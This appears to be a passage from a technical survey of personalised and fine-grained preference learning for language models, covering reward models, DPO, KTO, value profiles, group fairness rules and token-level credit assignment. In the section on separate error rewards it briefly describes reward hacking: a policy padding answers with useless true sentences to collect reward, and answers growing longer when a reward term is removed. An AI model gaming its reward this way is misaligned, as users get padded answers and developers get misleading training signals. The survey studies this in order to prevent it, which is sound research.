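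For example, suppose every training user cares twice as much about detail as about brevity, with weights of 1 on "brief" and 2 on "detailed" or some multiple of these. If the model's "brief" reward is too high by 2 and its "detailed" reward is too low by 1, the errors cancel out for all of them, since $1\times2 + 2\times(-1) = 0$. But for a new user who cares only about brevity, with weights of 1 and 0, the reward is wrong by 2. Adding another thousand training users with the same proportions would not reveal the error, but adding a few with weights of 2 and 1 would, because their rewards would be wrong by 3 and their choices would contradict the model's predictions.

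Kang proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for fast learning. When it holds, a simple learner keeps its total regret within a fixed limit, however long people use it, by repeatedly refitting to all the data and favouring the answers it currently scores highest. With stored data, reaching an expected regret of 0.0001 takes only about twice as many comparisons as reaching 0.01. When the condition fails, the total regret of every learner in the class Kang considers grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

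The theorem assumes a fixed set of users, so it does not strictly cover unseen ones. The extension to new users comes from research on transfer learning, which Kang cites as closely related. In that research, a representation learned from sufficiently varied tasks also works for new tasks. In the example, the base rewards must already be right, because a new user's feedback changes only the weights, and no choice of weights can correct wrong base rewards.

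The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed margin. Under that assumption, any model whose scores are close enough to the truth recommends exactly the right answers, but real people often find two answers about equally good. The theorem could explain some of the weak results on real data, since a large group of users may still have similar tastes. But a shortage of feedback from each person would weaken the results in the same way.

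### Written profiles and adjustment while answering

A written profile requires no comparisons. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) bases its profiles on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as security, achievement and stimulation. Each person rates how much they resemble the people described in 57 short portraits. Their score for a value is their average rating on the relevant portraits minus their overall average, so a negative score means that the value matters less to them than most of the other values.

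Few questions involve all 19 values. For each new question, a language model therefore rates every value's relevance, $\rho_v$, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the user's score $q_v$:

$$s_v = q_v\,\rho_v$$

The system then steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products of score and relevance. Suppose someone with scores of 1.2 for security, 0.4 for achievement and −0.8 for stimulation asks whether to leave a safe job for a start-up. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The system instructs the model to favour security and achievement, and to give little weight to stimulation. For a purely factual question about a sprained ankle, every relevance rating would be 0, and the system would leave the answer unchanged.

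Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of applying the chosen values. They named the values in the prompt, added a matching direction to the model's internal activations, or switched on a small set of extra weights trained for each value with DPO. The last two methods also used the prompt. The DPO loss does not depend on the user, because its preference pairs contrast an answer that expresses a value strongly with one that does not. All users therefore share one set of weights per value. Each question requires one additional classification, and a new user only has to fill in the questionnaire.

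The test used 1,501 invented dilemmas and 152 real profiles, selected for variety from a survey of 959 Americans. Answers steered towards the two chosen values matched the profiles better than answers from a model prompted with the person's demographic details or complete profile. Combining DPO weights with the prompt worked best. Values related to personal success and power were the hardest to steer towards.

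The profiles came from real people, but the evaluation measured how well the values expressed in an answer matched the profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say that they do not aim to predict what users would choose. A person who values security may still want to hear the case for the start-up. Still, the method addresses a common situation. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained a conflict between values.

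A stable profile suits matters of principle better than matters of style, where one person's taste can change with the subject. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, give the example of an annotator who preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing text for advice on last-minute studying. Averaging these choices would suit neither request. EXACT therefore keeps a separate description for each past prompt. From a fixed list of attributes such as "Direct", "Concise" and "Analytic", it selects a small set $A$ that makes

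$$\log\pi(y_w|x,A) - \log\pi(y_l|x,A)$$

as large as possible when the attributes are added to the prompt. This is DPO's comparison turned around: the model stays fixed and the search is over words. To avoid trying every combination, EXACT adds one attribute at a time, always the one that helps most. When a new question arrives, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses its attributes, which takes up about 5% of the total answering time. A newcomer has no past prompts, so the method has nothing to retrieve until they have made some comparisons.

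### Tracking preferences during use

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, also describe users in words, but keep several competing descriptions and revise them as the conversation proceeds. The system holds five hypotheses about what the user wants, each with a weight. After the user picks one of the answers on offer, a language model rates how good every answer would be if hypothesis $h_k$ were true. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these ratings into the probability $\hat P$ of the choice $a_t$ that the user actually made from the answers $C_t$, and each weight changes accordingly:

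$$w_t^{(k)} \;\propto\; w_{t-1}^{(k)}\,\hat P\big(a_t\,|\,x_t, C_t, h_k\big)$$

This is Bayes' rule with a language model's estimates in place of known probabilities. Suppose there are three hypotheses: the user wants brevity (weight 0.4), detail (0.4) or cautious wording (0.2). The user picks the long ankle answer. The estimated probability of that choice is 12% for someone who wants brevity, 88% for someone who wants detail and 50% for someone who wants caution. The weights become 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. Brevity keeps some weight, so it could recover if the user picks short answers a few times.

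Between these updates, the language model rewrites hypotheses to fit new evidence. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system resamples the set in proportion to the weights, merges near-duplicates and fills the empty places with new hypotheses. It skips messages that show no preference, such as greetings.

At the end of a conversation, HyperTrace blends the final weights into a long-term memory. The new evidence gets a share of

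$$\alpha_s = \big(1 - e^{-n}\big)\sqrt{1 - H(w)},$$

where $n$ is the number of usable turns and $H$ is the entropy of the weights, scaled so that it is 1 when they are all equal. After the single choice above, the share is about a third. If the hypotheses had ended level, it would be zero and the memory would stay as it was. The memory labels each hypothesis with its topic, so that a taste for brief answers about code need not affect a conversation about grief.

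HyperTrace changes no model weights and works with closed commercial models. For a new user, it starts with five hypotheses based on their first message. But every usable turn requires several extra language model calls to revise and score the hypotheses, whereas Meta Reward Modeling requires one gradient step on two numbers.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on the recorded choices of 50 real people from PRISM, each with more than 20 turns. After 20 turns, it predicted which answer the person would choose 61.4% of the time. The best competing method, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences, was right 54.4% of the time. On PersonaMem-v2, where the users are simulated, the scores were 37.7% and 30.4%.

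The seven-point lead on PRISM is uncertain. The 50 participants had 1,206 turns in total, which leaves only about 200 after each person's first 20. With so few predictions, the margin of error could be as large as the lead itself. Participants also chose among answers that several standard chatbots had already written, so the test measures how well HyperTrace can predict which of these answers a person likes. It does not measure whether that person would prefer the answers a model writes with HyperTrace's help.

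## When users want contradictory things

Giving each user a different answer works only if developers can tell that the users really disagree. Labels can also contradict each other because people label carelessly or because one person wants different things at different times. Suppose 60% of the labels for the ankle question favour the short answer and 40% favour the long one. Any of the populations below would produce that split.

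| Source of contradiction | What the users want | What repeated labels from one user would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Everyone slightly prefers the short answer but often picks carelessly | About 60% short, at random |
| Disagreement | 60% firmly want the short answer and 40% the long one | All short or all long |
| Conflicting aims | Everyone wants the short answer when in a hurry, which is 60% of the time | About 60% short, depending on the occasion |

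The best response depends on why the labels conflict. If the cause is noise, everyone should get the short answer. If users disagree with each other, each should get the answer they prefer. If users have conflicting aims, the assistant should find out whether the user is in a hurry. But the pooled labels are identical in all three cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same reward gap of 0.41. User identities and repeated labels would reveal disagreement between users. To separate conflicting aims from noise, the log would also have to record the occasion for each label.

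### KTO's theorem on contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a result about a prompt with two possible outputs, A and B, where people prefer A in a share $p > 1/2$ of the labels and B in the rest. As in the earlier ankle example, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose $p = 0.6$, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.3. Only the ratio of these probabilities matters. The labels multiply the odds of A against B by 1.5, from 1:3 to 1:2, so DPO's best policy still makes B twice as likely as A, although most people prefer A.

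With each preference split into a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and both weights set to 1, KTO's loss for this prompt is

$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma(u_A) + 0.2\,\sigma(u_B),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scaled gains of the two outputs. An update raises $u_A$ and lowers $u_B$, so the policy moves towards A.

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's update, which makes the two methods look more different than they are. DPO also moves towards A at first, but it stops when the odds reach 1:2. KTO's loss keeps falling until the policy always produces A, although the gradient shrinks along the way. The result for DPO depends heavily on $\beta$. With the common setting of 0.1, A ends up about 19 times as likely as B.

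Ethayarajh and colleagues count KTO's tendency to favour the majority as an advantage when feedback is inconsistent. This is true if the 40% of labels that favour B are mistakes, but if they come from people with different needs, the model will serve those people less well. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off people fare. They also warn that people's preferences may grow more alike as they use such models.

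Setting KTO's weights also involves a choice about fairness, because the weights determine how much approval an output needs when users disagree. The formula in the proof implies that training pushes an output's probability up only if its share of thumbs up exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. With the median person's loss aversion of 2.25, the threshold is a large majority, 69%, so training would push down both A and B, and B harder. The mild gain-seeking that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend lowers the threshold to as little as 40%.

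### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the labeller's identity, their aim at the time or a random lapse. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally common in the data, a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

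$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b).$$

This is the average probability that answer $a$ beats the other answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$. If the hidden context is only noise that is independent and similar for every answer, the ranking generally matches the order of the answers' average usefulness.

When users really disagree, the ranking can be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information makes an answer 0.05 less useful to 80% of students and 0.9 more useful to the other 20%. Including it raises average usefulness by 0.14, but 80% of students prefer the answer without it when they compare the two, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.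 Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. A labeller who likes the long ankle answer best and the short one second can help the long one by claiming to prefer a useless answer to the short one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learner proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the Median-of-MLEs, that largely removes this incentive.

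Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The loss when answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $a$'s mean is one point higher, the model gives it a 92% chance of winning when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

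Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, in which half the labels say which answer is more helpful and half which is less harmful. When they trained on both halves without marking which was which, the text of the answers explained 53% of the estimated variation in reward, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. They then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and terribly by the other. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Using the bottom 1%, with a version of the method that has a fixed set of reward levels, reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

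A wide range is a useful warning that something is missing from the data, but we can't tell the cause from the range alone, because careless labelling and two groups with opposing preferences can both produce one.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward with a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$. The policy then maximises the objective of whichever group does worst:

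$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with expectation-maximisation, so they don't need to be known in advance. The procedure alternates between estimating which group's preferences each piece of feedback reflects and refitting the reward models. It requires some record of who gave which labels, because anonymous pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of labeller.

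The table below shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The scores are made up and run from 0 to 1.

| Ankle answer | Usefulness to the 60% who like short answers | Usefulness to the 40% who like long answers | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Short or long, depending on the user | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

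If everyone has to get the same answer, a majority vote selects the short one, maximising average usefulness selects the long one, and the worst-off rule selects the medium one. The Borda count also selects the short answer if people always choose the answer that is more useful to them.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment with film reviews in which a majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. A model trained on a single reward produced very positive text without regard to conciseness. They also prove that the error in how a single reward represents a group's preferences has a minimum size, which is larger for groups with more unusual preferences and for groups that make up a smaller share of the population.

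The worst-off rule requires developers to decide how to compare groups' rewards, because the data can't determine this. Adding one point to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. The rule also ignores the size of each group. If only 1% of users liked long answers, it would still select the medium answer, although the other 99% would prefer the short one.

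### How much average usefulness pooled training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average usefulness to the average the method achieves. Their users choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in usefulness multiplied by a sharpness $k$. At $k = 5$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

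If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

however many users take part. This limit is 1.08 at $k = 1$ and 2.5 at $k = 5$.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. With $k = 5$, suppose 2% of users give answer A a usefulness of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 98% give A 0 and every other answer about 0.008. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. A's average usefulness is 0.020 and that of the others is 0.0079, but the votes don't distinguish A from the other answers.

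For large $k$, the distortion of standard RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this limit, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the permitted KL divergence would beat in an average head-to-head vote.

The exponential result applies only when the training comparisons cover answers very different from those the reference model tends to write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original work, analyses RLHF with capped rewards. It finds that if the comparisons and the reference model have the same distribution of answers, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Disagreement between users therefore does not usually ruin RLHF by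 itself. The risk is greater for developers who train on stored answers from models very different from the reference model.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, such as an age bracket and a country. Their algorithm extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, even when groups overlap, and still requires only one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the old limit still applies. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the best achievable usefulness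 instead of 78%.

### Evidence of real disagreement

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, such as whether they emphasised religious tradition or secular reasoning. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around a balance of values, but many people leaned clearly to one side or the other. Some of this spread must be chance, because the two value scales together are based on only about 14 choices per person.

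The models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 of them on the same prompts, and nearly all of the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average.

When all the answers on offer reflect similar values, feedback on them hides disagreement among users. If a grieving user would like a religious message but every answer is secular, their label cannot show that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%.

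The Community Alignment dataset, built with this approach, contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and annotators took part in many conversations, so researchers can check whether the same people differ consistently. Because the answers differ in values by design, the dataset is less suitable for estimating how often people disagree about chatbots' normal answers.

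### Should models learn personal preferences?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. The argument is most convincing when only one person reads an answer and it affects nobody else, because a compromise then has no benefit. In the table of ankle answers, answering each user separately gives both groups their highest score, which no shared answer does.

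The argument also gets stronger as answers vary in more ways. If 40% of users are in the minority on formality, 40% on detail and 40% on tone, and these tastes are independent, then 78% of users are in the minority on at least one of them. Gârbacea adds that people satisfied with today's models have never seen a personalised alternative.

The practical evidence is weaker. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation. But Kang describes the evidence as mixed and cites research in which methods without personalisation often did as well or better. Tests with the people whose feedback trained the models have found only a small gain over training on pooled feedback.

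Users may seem to disagree because their labels are noisy. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the short answer and picks it 60% of the time. A personal model trained on three labels from each user would wrongly classify about 35% of them as preferring the long one, while a pooled model would get everyone's preference right. Gârbacea replies that unstable preferences call for better models of each person. But a better model still requires enough labels from that person, or has to use other people's.

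Personal preferences also leave some conflicts unresolved:

- **Outputs that affect other people.** A user may want a convincing message that spreads a rumour about a neighbour. The message could suit the user perfectly, but the neighbour never gave any feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise warn that a more helpful model may benefit one person at the expense of society.
- **Shared tools.** A hospital leaflet or the summary of a meeting has to be the same for all its readers. Personal rewards can help to predict how each reader would react, but someone still has to choose between the majority, the average and the worst-off reader.
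- **Facts.** Some users would prefer an answer that confirms a false belief. Their preference has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

### Limits on personalisation

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation needs limits. In her proposal, style, tone, length and technical level may adapt freely, but topics involving values or strong emotions require transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm remain the same for everyone.

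Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made a similar proposal in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models...* (2024). Governments would set the outer limits, the organisations that provide models could add their own, and users' preferences would apply within both.

One objection is that someone has to set the limits. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a process for challenging the results, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. But this process also combines preferences, so a minority that loses the vote on answers may lose the vote on limits too. Limits set by governments or companies may also reflect their own interests.

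The categories can also overlap. The length of an answer about an injured ankle is a matter of style, but a very short answer might leave out that someone who can't put weight on the foot may need an X-ray. A system that has learned that a user dislikes warnings would still have to include this one.

Critics also argue that shared behaviour makes AI systems accountable, because regulators can't inspect a different model for every user. Gârbacea replies that the parts that matter for safety would not vary. Auditors would still have to test this on users with very different profiles, since a warning shown to one might not be shown to another.

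## Feedback on parts and qualities of an answer

A short answer about an injured ankle can suit a user's taste and still leave out a warning the user needs. A single thumbs up or down cannot record both facts. Fine-grained feedback can, and it can be finer in three independent ways:

- **Where it points.** Feedback can apply to a whole answer, a sentence, a span of words or a single token. For an image, it can mark a region.
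- **What it rates.** It can give one overall verdict or separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and relevance.
- **How people express it.** They can give a binary label, a score, an edit or a comment in words.

Suppose an assistant answers the question about a sprained ankle with "Rest the ankle and keep it raised. Hold ice directly against the skin for an hour. The ankle joins the leg to the foot." The first sentence is good advice. The second is dangerous, because ice can burn bare skin. The third is true but useless. The answer also omits the advice that someone who can't put weight on the foot should see a doctor.

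| Feedback | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs down | Write all three sentences less often |
| Two stars out of five | The same, but with less urgency than after one star |
| Accuracy 2, relevance 3, completeness 1 | Which qualities to improve, but not where |
| Sentence by sentence: good, bad, bad | Keep the first sentence and avoid the others, but not why |
| "directly" and "an hour" marked as false | Which claims to avoid, but not what to write instead |
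| Edit to "Hold ice wrapped in a towel against the skin for 20 minutes" | Which words to replace, and with what |
| "Won't that burn my skin?" | What is wrong and why, if the model can tell which words the user means |

When an answer leaves out a warning, annotators have no words to mark. They can draw attention to the omission only by judging the whole answer, adding the warning in an edit or writing a comment.

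### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output led to the judgement it received. DPO and KTO do not do this. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, and both losses multiply the whole sum by one factor. A thumbs down therefore lowers the probability of "Rest the ankle" along with that of the mistaken "for an hour". Much of this unwanted effect cancels out over many examples, since advice to rest also appears in answers that people like. Locating the error should therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed, and should help most when answers are long or mistakes are rare.

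Smaller units are not always better, because a reward model's scores for single tokens are noisy. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, express the trade-off as a total error:

$$\text{error} = m\,\nu^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \sum_{i\in G_j}(d_i - g_j)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of segments, $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d_i$ is the credit that token $i$ deserves and $g_j$ is the reward given to every token in segment $G_j$. Suppose each sentence of the ankle answer has ten tokens, which deserve credits of +1, −1 and 0 in the three sentences, and the noise variance is 1. One reward for the whole answer gives an error of 21, one per sentence gives 3, and one per token gives 30. The formula assumes that errors are independent and so cancel when averaged over a segment. If a reward model's errors are in the same direction throughout a sentence, longer segments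 help less.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each type of error and let each one score text in units of its own size. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_{k,j})\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

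$R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_{k,j}$ is the position of the segment's last token, which receives the score. The final term is the usual penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to be less toxic. An existing toxicity detector scored the text after each sentence, and the reward for that sentence was the fall in toxicity since the previous one. These rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text, apart from a constant, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of credit assignment. Wu and colleagues generated four continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score for each prompt. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence.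 Sentence-level rewards also kept the text more fluent. The same detector supplied the rewards and the final measurement, but this was true for both methods.

The second task was answering questions from supplied passages with a small model, T5-large. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unsupported claims, and missing information. The first two reward models gave each segment +1 or −1, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used, the ankle answer might earn the following rewards before the completeness score:

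| Sentence | Relevance (weight 0.3) | Accuracy (weight 0.5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest the ankle and keep it raised. | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Hold ice directly against the skin for an hour. | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| The ankle joins the leg to the foot. | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |

The useless third sentence earns a positive reward because it is true. A policy could add more sentences like it and collect 0.2 for each, so dense rewards can be easier to exploit than a single score. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the model copied large parts of the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, while its overlap with human-written answers fell. Halving the relevance weight, from 0.4 to 0.2, made answers 46% longer. But the total reward doesn't have to grow with length. In the toxicity task, an extra sentence earned a reward only if it changed the score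 of the whole text.

In the main comparison, annotators judged 200 answers and found fewer factual errors with fine-grained rewards than with a reward model trained on overall preferences. They rated the fine-grained answer as more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred the overall quality of the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases and that of the other answer in 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

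Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, about the same as comparing four answers, while writing a good answer takes about 15. The fine-grained labels were also easier to learn from. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. But developers have to define suitable error types for each task, and Nikulkov (2026) argues in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that marking errors by hand cannot scale to the amounts of data used in modern training.

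Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. One might mark only "directly" in the advice about ice, while another marks everything from "directly" to "an hour". When two people marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on exact boundaries but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on whole sentences or clauses. This is less precise, but it removes labelling differences that have little to do with the error.

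### Sentence rewards from whole-answer labels

Most existing datasets contain only verdicts on whole answers. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use such verdicts to learn a reward $s_i$ for each sentence, defined as the change in the reward model's output when the sentence is added:

$$s_i = b_i - b_{i-1}, \qquad \text{reward for the whole answer} = \sum_i w_i\,s_i$$

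Here $b_i$ is the output after the first $i$ sentences. If the output is 0 before the ankle answer, 1.0 after its first sentence, −0.5 after the second and −0.6 after the third, the sentence rewards are 1.0, −1.5 and −0.1. An attention mechanism produces the weights $w_i$ by learning how much each sentence matters to the whole answer. If the weights were equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel, leaving an ordinary whole-answer reward model. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted total, so nobody has to label individual sentences.

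This reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, was 2.7 points more accurate than an ordinary one on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 answer pairs. Qiu and colleagues then used it to train a 3B model, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The table gives the win rates of the model trained with sentence rewards.

| Compared with | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
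| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| The same sentence-level model, giving only one reward per answer | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, applied after each sentence | 76.5 | 59.5 |

Correcting for length almost eliminates the advantage over an ordinary reward model. Applying the ordinary model after each sentence worked much worse than applying it once at the end, probably because it was trained only to score complete answers.

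Whole-answer labels also don't always show which part of an answer caused its rating. If answers with bad advice about ice usually contain useless sentences too, the reward model may attribute a low rating to the wrong sentence.

Li and colleagues start a new segment wherever a reward model's token scores change sharply, then skip the segments that contradict the label on the whole answer. If the ankle answer got a thumbs down, training would ignore its first sentence and lower the probability of the others. Segments don't have to follow punctuation, so a sentence that states a false belief and then corrects it can be split. In tests on about 1,000 prompts, judged by people together with GPT-4, skipping these segments raised win rates by about ten points over the same training without skipping. On standard benchmarks, the average improvement was 1.3%.

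### Token rewards

*TLCR* (2024) obtains token labels from edits, but GPT-4 does the editing. GPT-4 sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and changes the rejected answer as little as possible to make it better. A program then finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. Tokens that GPT-4 removed count as negative, tokens that it added count as positive, and the rest are neutral. From these labels, a second model learns the probability $D$ that a token is positive in its context, and the token's reward is

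$$r_t = 2D(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}) - 1.$$

If $D$ is 0.1 for "hour" in the advice about ice, the reward is −0.8. A neutral token has a $D$ of about 0.5 and a reward of about zero. *TLCR* reports consistent gains on tests of open-ended writing over both whole-answer rewards and fixed token rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

A person chooses between the answers, and GPT-4 supplies the reason for the choice. If the rejected ankle answer was both curt and dangerous, GPT-4 might rewrite its tone even though the person objected to the advice about ice. The token labels would then look like precise human feedback, although the person only chose between the answers. Comparing GPT-4's edits with marks from the people who made the choices would show how often this happens.

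Nikulkov's method learns token rewards without edits or marks. Its name for the result, a value function, has a different meaning in reinforcement learning from the one in prospect theory. It is the reward that one can expect at the end, given what has happened so far. For an answer with tokens $y_0,\dots,y_K$, the aim is

$$r_k = \mathbb{E}\big[r_K\,|\,x,y_0,\dots,y_k\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward model's output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is its final score. An ordinary reward model learns only $r_K$. Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

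$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \bar r_k\big)^2$$

The bars mark outputs that training treats as constants, so the earlier prediction moves towards the later one. The first term compares every output with the final score, and the second compares neighbouring outputs, which should differ only when a token adds new information. PPO's value network usually learns from these two kinds of target.

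Nikulkov tested the reward models on held-out preference pairs. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred answer higher, first with both answers in full and then with only the first half of each. The middle row for each base model uses DPO's implied reward, which can also be summed token by token.

| Base model | Reward model | Full answers | First halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 92.6 | 51.1 |
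| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO's implied reward | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the two added terms | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | DPO's implied reward | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | With the two added terms | 93.6 | 88.9 |

The ordinary Llama reward model is little better than chance on half-finished answers, which helps to explain why Qiu and colleagues got poor results when they applied such a model after each sentence. The gain from the added terms was much smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy on first halves rose from 52.3% to 57.6%. High accuracy on first halves also doesn't prove that a model has located errors, since its scores may depend on an early sign of quality such as style.

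A token's credit is the change in expected reward, $r_k - r_{k-1}$. In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The expected reward drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as the model gets the later numbers right.

This credit measures how much a phrase changes the expected reward, not how bad the phrase is in itself. Suppose half the answers that begin with "Rest the ankle" then give sound advice about ice and receive a reward of 1, while the other half give dangerous advice and receive −1. The expected reward after the first sentence is 0, so the dangerous sentence has a credit of −1. If nine in ten such answers gave dangerous advice, the expected reward after the first sentence would be −0.8, and the same dangerous sentence would have a credit of only −0.2. The previous expectation acts much like a reference point, although Nikulkov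 does not apply a prospect-theory curve to the difference.

The method can find some errors in mathematical reasoning without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, which tests this ability, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method using only whole-answer labels. A much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3, so step labels are probably still worth collecting where precise error detection matters.

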